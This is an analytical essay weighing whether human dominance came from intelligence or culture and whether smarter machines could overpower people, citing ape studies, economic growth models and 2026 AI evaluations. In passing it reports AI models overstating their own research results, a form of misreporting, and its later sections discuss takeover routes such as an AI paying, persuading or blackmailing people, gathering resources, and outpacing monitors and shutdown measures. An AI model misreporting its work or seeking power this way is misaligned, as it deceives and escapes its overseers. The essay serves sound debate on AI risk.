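If culture explains human dominance, a chimpanzee raised in a human home should pick up much of that culture. Several psychologists have tried this. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki as if she were their daughter, and after years of training she could say about four words. A chimpanzee's throat is badly suited to speech, so later researchers used signs or keyboards and got further. Kanzi, a bonobo who learned to use a keyboard of symbols, carried out 72 percent of 660 unfamiliar spoken requests in a study published in 1993, slightly more than a two-year-old girl did.

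Primatologists disagree about how much such cases show. Some think human upbringing inflates the apes' abilities, while *The Evolution of Intelligence* calls it a mistake to dismiss the apes' best achievements for that reason. Even on the most generous reading, a wide gap remains between apes and humans. Unlike Kanzi, the girl went on to hold conversations, and no ape raised in a human household has become able to run one.

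When schools in Nicaragua began bringing deaf children together in the late 1970s, they had no sign language in common, and their teachers did not know one. The children invented one within a few years, and younger pupils made its grammar richer. Humans can evidently start a culture as well as absorb one, provided they have other people to do it with.

Together these cases are good evidence that the capacity for human culture lies in the individual brain, but they do not show that this capacity is general intelligence. It could be a narrower ability to copy, teach and attend to what others mean, as Herrmann's team thought.

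Intelligence and social learning may be hard to separate. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species, in zoos with similar conditions. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems on their own, as one would expect if selection for social learning also improves individual learning. With only two species compared, something other than sociability may explain the difference. But if the result holds more widely, intelligence versus social learning is partly a false choice, because a brain that gets better at one tends to get better at the other.

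### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued with Yudkowsky about this in a series of blog posts in late 2008, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In the opening posts, Hanson discusses Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help build still better tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but a few years later it had lost most of its funding and broken up, without coming close to displacing anyone. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate across a large community.

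Yudkowsky asked why the human brain took over the world and Engelbart did not. His answer was cumulative advantage, where each win makes the next one easier, and the speed at which a competitor's output improves the competitor itself. He also objected to a list of great leaps that included farming and industry alongside animal and human brains, writing that farming "sets too low a standard".

Hanson has the stronger argument about the size of the effect. Human brains hardly changed between the first farms and the first factories, and most of the shift in total mammal biomass toward humans and livestock has come since 1850. If farming is too low a standard, it is odd that hunter-gatherers with the same brains had so much less power.

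But another of Hanson's observations supports Yudkowsky. Hanson noted that farming and industry left competitors more equal than some earlier innovations had, and he attributed this mainly to information leaking between groups. A hunter could take up farming after watching a farmer, but a chimpanzee could not, however long it watched. Culture explains well why some human societies became more powerful than others, but chimpanzees' inability to share in those advances has to do with their brains.

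### The long wait

The timing suggests that a better brain was not enough to make humans dominant. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, after 96 percent of that time had passed. Cities came later, and industry has existed for less than 0.1 percent of the species' history.

Earlier humans went even longer with little change in their tools. *Homo erectus* had a brain at least twice the size of a living ape's and about three-quarters the size of a modern human's, yet for over a million years the handaxe was almost the only tool in the archaeological record.

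David Chapman, quoted in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, says that "for hundreds of thousands of years humans were not more powerful than chimpanzees". Brad DeLong, in *Would You Have Bet on the East African Plains Ape*, thinks humans were still marginal 75,000 years ago and that their later success depended on a narrow and lucky path. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, similarly argues that much of the gap in understanding between people and chimpanzees is recent. For example, nobody understood evolution by natural selection until the nineteenth century, though people had long had brains capable of it.

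Chapman goes too far. *Homo erectus* had reached Southeast Asia by 1.6 million years ago and was probably controlling fire by 800,000 years ago, while chimpanzees never left Africa. Around half of all large land mammal species died out between 50,000 and 3,000 years ago. The climate was changing, but hunters also helped to kill them off, in many places before anyone there farmed. Our World in Data estimates that the total weight of land mammals fell from about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago to 90 million tonnes 10,000 years ago. These figures are rough, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that people who quote them routinely ignore the uncertainty. Still, Stone Age humans affected other species in ways that no other ape has.

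Humans may have taken so long to start farming because their brains were still evolving. Simon Neubauer and colleagues found in 2018 that human skulls reached their modern, rounder shape only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. That shortens the delay but does not eliminate it. People in the Middle East, China, New Guinea and the Americas later took up farming independently, within several thousand years of one another. Their ancestors had separated long before, so a late improvement to the brain is an unlikely cause. The end of the last ice age is a more likely one, because the ice age's dry and erratic climate had made farming very hard.

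Compounding also makes a long wait less surprising. The economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993 that more people produce more ideas and that better technology supports more people. If technology grows at a rate proportional to population P, and population keeps pace with technology, then

dP/dt = kP²

where k is a constant. Going from P to 2P takes a time of 1/(2kP), so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first doubling uses up half of all the time the process will ever take, and for most of its history almost nothing seems to happen.

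Real populations have followed this pattern very roughly. Klotz gives a figure of perhaps a few hundred thousand people 70,000 years ago. Getting from 300,000 to 8 billion takes between 14 and 15 doublings, which at a steady pace would be one every 4,800 years or so. The latest took about 48. (The model has failed since the 1960s, as richer people have had fewer children.)

Humans had very little power for millennia, then gained a great deal with the same brain. The brain could still have started their rise to dominance, but it could not have been enough on its own.

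Something in the human brain was almost certainly necessary for human dominance. No other species has built a cumulative culture of any size, and apes raised among humans have not been able to acquire ours. But other things were necessary too. Killer whales have large brains and traditions, but they live in water, where they cannot light a fire. Humans also had hands, language and, eventually, a mild climate and enough people to preserve knowledge.

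General intelligence was not enough for Strain's men, or for any small band of hunters. We have only one case from which to judge whether it is enough for a large population with hands and plenty of time. The chapter's second premise is therefore about half right, and it would be safer to say that human brains made cumulative culture possible and that culture made humans dominant. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this wording without conceding much, since learning from others is one way of learning across many domains. But they would then need to show that machines can use and extend accumulated knowledge as well as think.

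## Would more intelligent machines take the advantage?

If human brains made culture possible and culture made humans dominant, a machine would have to match both human brains and human culture to take humans' place. Yudkowsky and Soares begin with the brain and give several reasons to think machines could far surpass it.

### Speed, copies and memory

Their most striking reason is speed. A fast neuron fires a few hundred times a second, while a transistor, the tiny switch in computer chips, can switch billions of times a second, about ten million times as fast. The chapter makes a more cautious estimate by assuming that the work of one neural firing takes 1,000 transistor operations, and by comparing a billion switches a second with a hundred firings. A machine could then think 1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000 times as fast as a person.

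Neither number measures the speed of thought. A neuron combines signals from thousands of others, which is far more than one transistor does, and the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons all work at once. Even a chip with fast transistors is often limited by how quickly it can fetch data from memory.

Suppose a language model has 500 billion weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and must read all of them to produce each word or piece of a word. If each weight takes up one byte, ten chips that each read 5 trillion bytes a second need 0.01 seconds to read them all. One user can then get at most 100 pieces a second, or about 75 words. People speak two or three words a second, so the model is roughly 30 times as fast, but it loses that lead if it needs 30 times as many words to reach an answer.

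Even a thirtyfold lead in thinking speed would matter a great deal in a contest, because the faster side would have a month to think for every day the other side had, and machines also don't need sleep.

Copying may matter more than speed. Raising a human adult takes about 20 years, as AI Frontiers points out, while copying a program takes moments. A company that trains one AI to be an excellent chemist can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. Yudkowsky and Soares think this advantage is so large that even an AI on the level of a "moderately genius human" would defeat humanity.

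According to Reason, the book also credits machines with perfect memory and the ability to modify their own design. The first claim overstates what present systems can do. A computer stores files exactly, but a language model blends its training text into its weights and often reproduces it inaccurately, so it has to look things up. Self-modification is more plausible, since AI systems already help engineers build their successors, while people cannot redesign their own brains.

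There is no known ceiling on intelligence near the human level. The brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and neither limit applies to a data centre. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports the argument that nothing in physics keeps silicon minds inferior to biological ones. That seems right, though it leaves open how many resources each further improvement would require.

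### How general is AI in late 2026?

The leading AI systems of late 2026 can write software, prove theorems and answer questions about photographs. They are far more general than AlphaGo, but they still make mistakes that few people would.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Given several tries, all five succeeded in every group of related questions. But their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right on every try and every close variant of a question. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73 percent of the wrong answers.

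Such lapses matter for long tasks. If a model gets each step right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it completes four steps without a mistake about 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴), but a hundred steps only about 5 percent of the time. It can do much better if it corrects its errors. The exam makes models look worse than they usually are, because it uses only starting questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries.

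Research is a harder test of generality. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The models' write-ups described greater success. The test used only one human method, so another might have given a different figure.

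By contrast, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a study by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The study found that the capabilities of Anthropic's models are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much.

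The two findings are compatible because Epoch AI tested models working alone, while METR studied a company in which people choose the problems and models do much of the work. An assistant can double a team's speed without being able to replace the team. Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, also suggest useful but incomplete ability. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models averaged 65 percent by the standards Epoch AI applies to people. An earlier attempt to hand one researcher's tasks to models had failed on every task.

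### Can one scale rank such different minds?

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel would call this pattern "strange intelligence". In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), they accept that intelligence is the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, but deny that anyone can reduce it to a single number without arbitrary choices. There are too many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each counts.

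Suppose a machine scores 9 for mathematics, 9 for planning and 2 for vision, and a person scores 5, 5 and 8. With equal weights, the machine scores higher overall, by 6.7 to 6. If vision counts for half and the other skills for a quarter each, the person scores higher, by 6.5 to 5.5. The machine would score higher under every weighting only if it were better at every skill.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that one absurd failure does not prove that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions do not prove that people lack it. By the same reasoning, a high IQ test score does not show that a system is broadly able. They expect machines to keep combining superhuman strengths with surprising weaknesses, and think a mind that surpasses people at virtually everything is much less likely.

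This makes "more intelligent" vaguer than it appears in the chapter, but it does not defeat the argument. Some skills matter more than others for controlling the world, and humans came to dominate chimpanzees without being better at climbing. A machine that could plan, invent and persuade better than people might gain the advantage even if it could not count coffee mugs.

Weaknesses do matter if an opponent can find them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that one can be sure Stockfish will beat any human at chess without knowing which moves it will play, and that the same holds for a superintelligence in a conflict with humanity. But in 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against one of the best Go programs, which many people would have thought equally sure to win. He used a weakness that Tony Wang and colleagues had found by training another program to look for one.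 The Go program misjudged the safety of large rings of stones. People may not get as many chances to look for weaknesses in a superintelligence.

### Intelligence and power

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual reasoning for expecting a superintelligence to take control. On this reasoning, it would be so much better than people at planning, persuasion and finding patterns that it could anticipate and counter any attempt to stop it.

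Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same as power. The difference is hard to see in chess because both players start with the same pieces. If Stockfish had only a king and pawns against a full set, an ordinary club player would beat it. In any conflict with machines, people would start with control of the power stations, the chip factories and the armies.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop this objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that people have it because of their technology rather than their intelligence. People today can do far more than people in the ice age could, though their brains are much the same. On this view, AI is one more technology that adds to human power. They would use measures such as monitoring, emergency shutdowns and giving each system access only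 to what its job requires to stop capable systems from acquiring power of their own.

Chapman, in *Better without AI*, likewise doubts that anything more intelligent than humans would be unimaginably more powerful. He attributes the growth of human power over the last few thousand years to cultural evolution, and says intelligence's role in developing technology is "mainly unknown".

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, also argued in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that human success does not come from individual intelligence, so a machine that surpasses an individual has not surpassed humanity. On her account, a fair comparison would set the machine against many people working together with the best available tools, including AI systems that have no aims of their own.

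These objections are right that being cleverer than any one person does not necessarily mean a machine could overpower eight billion people. But technology does not explain human power independently of intelligence, because inventing and using technology takes intelligence. If machines became better than people at both, the power that technology brings could pass to them as well, unless people kept it out of their reach.

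Better tools may not keep people level with machines either. For a few years in the 2000s, a person and a chess program together could beat the best programs playing alone. Today a human partner adds little or nothing. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that the wider world, unlike chess, is too unpredictable for long-range cleverness to help much, so people using narrower AI tools could keep up. A contributor to the AI Impacts wiki finds this unlikely, since people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

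### Machines that inherit human culture

Developers train language models on a large share of everything people have written, so a new model starts with much of the knowledge that took humanity thousands of years to accumulate. Grace's objection would be decisive against a machine that had to work everything out for itself, like Isaac Strain's men, who starved in Darien because they lacked what the Cuna knew.

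However, much useful knowledge is not in any text. Craftspeople learn some of it through practice, companies keep some of it secret, and some of it does not exist yet, such as how customers will respond to a product that nobody has sold.

Copying could also let machines pass on what they learn far more faithfully than human teachers do. Once training has changed a model's weights to give it a new skill, every copy of the updated model has that skill. But a present-day model does not usually change its weights when it learns something on a job, so it has to leave notes for other copies, much as people do for each other.

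Copies also share their mistakes. If five independent checkers each miss a fault 20 percent of the time, all five will miss it only about 0.03 percent of the time (0.2⁵). Five identical copies may all miss it in the same 20 percent of cases. Human communities are strong partly because their members think differently, and a community of copies would need another source of that variety.

Machines can already help add to what they inherit, at least in mathematics, where they can work with human mathematicians and a computer can check every step of a formal proof. A team of machines trying to run a company or take over a country would get slower and less reliable feedback.

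### Markets, weather and rivals

Another objection is that some things are too complicated for any mind to predict. Reason argues that markets, societies and ecosystems react to whatever anyone does to them, so a superintelligence that tried to steer civilisation would face the same uncertainties as human planners. It would also have to compete with markets and societies, which do some predicting and steering themselves.

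Chaos theory makes part of this precise. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error doubles every d days, a forecast with an initial error e stays within a tolerable error E for

T = d × log₂(E/e) days.

If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days, and a further thousandfold improvement adds another 20. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* concludes that chaotic systems offer diminishing returns to intelligence. Neil Lawrence, quoted in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, says forecasters normally reach a point beyond which "things become too misty to compute any more".

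But a planner may not need to predict the details. AI Impacts also notes that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system, such as that July will be warmer than January. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the same argument would rule out human planning, which plainly works to some extent. The advantage of a more intelligent machine depends on whether people have already found most of the predictable patterns in the world. Nobody knows, but machines have found patterns that people had missed, which is evidence that many remain.

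A competitor also only needs to predict better than its rivals. Early hunters helped wipe out most of the largest land animals without understanding ecosystems. Investors can likewise profit from the stock market without understanding all of it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes how the investor Warren Buffett made $12 billion in six years by judging a single company, Bank of America, better than other investors.

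Small advantages add up when there are many chances to use them. Someone who wins 52 percent of even bets has about an 89 percent chance of being ahead after 1,000 of them. Slowly outcompeting people in business might work the same way. A sudden attempt to seize power is more like a single bet, where the same advantage gives only a 52 percent chance of success, and a failed attempt would put people on their guard. A superintelligence might have a much bigger advantage, but unpredictability would help the defenders more in a contest it could enter only once than in a repeated one.

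### Experiments, factories and permission

Even a mind that predicted better than everyone else would sometimes have to wait for the results of physical experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares concede on the supplement's page *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* that thinking a thousand times faster need not produce technology a thousand times faster.

They compare it to a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip takes 72 minutes and is only 2.5 times as fast. In general, if a fraction p of the work speeds up by a factor s, the whole job speeds up by

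1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

which can never exceed 1/(1 − p). Here the limit is 3, however fast the car.

The authors reply that a clever mind can also shorten the time experiments take. It can get more from old data, run many tests at once, replace slow tests with simulations, or build a device that works whichever theory is true. They cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget after researchers improved their methods. They add that Einstein did not need to wait for the 1919 eclipse to know that general relativity was right, because it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit.

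These examples show that the limit can move, but not that it can move very far. The genome project still took 13 years. Einstein worked in a field where a few clean measurements could settle a great deal, whereas about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, often for reasons nobody foresaw. Kraus accepts that the authors' techniques could bring very large speed-ups, but doubts they would make it easy to invent something like the microscopic self-replicating factories in the book's story.

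Physical resources raise a similar question about the speed of growth. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that hardly anyone has tried to work out what large numbers of AI workers could build, and how soon. The only public attempt it identifies is by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plentiful robot labour and found that the system's capacity could double in weeks. If he is right, energy would not hold machines back for long once they had the robots, which they do not have today.

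Until then, machines depend on people to act for them. AI Frontiers describes how they might get this help by paying, persuading or blackmailing people. A language model with an account on X, @Truth_Terminal, asked its audience for money to rent a server and came to hold more than $50 million in donated cryptocurrency. This case shows that a program without a body can acquire resources, though persuading people to give money to an amusing program is much easier than persuading them to give up control of their country.

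People could make it harder for more intelligent machines to take the advantage. Kraus suggests tighter security at AI companies and biology laboratories, and cheap AI models that continuously read what the more powerful ones write. He adds that by the time a superintelligence appears, there may be billions of other capable AI agents that could help resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep those agents on humanity's side. Kraus thinks that aligning them might be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares expect, and need not be perfect to prevent most of them from conspiring.

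People's most direct safeguard is their control over what an AI is permitted to do, but they have reasons to loosen it. An AI that can send payments, order supplies and run a laboratory is more useful than one that has to ask each time. Competing companies may therefore hand over, one task at a time, the advantages that Narayanan and Kapoor want people to keep. Machines could then gain power without having to win a conflict.
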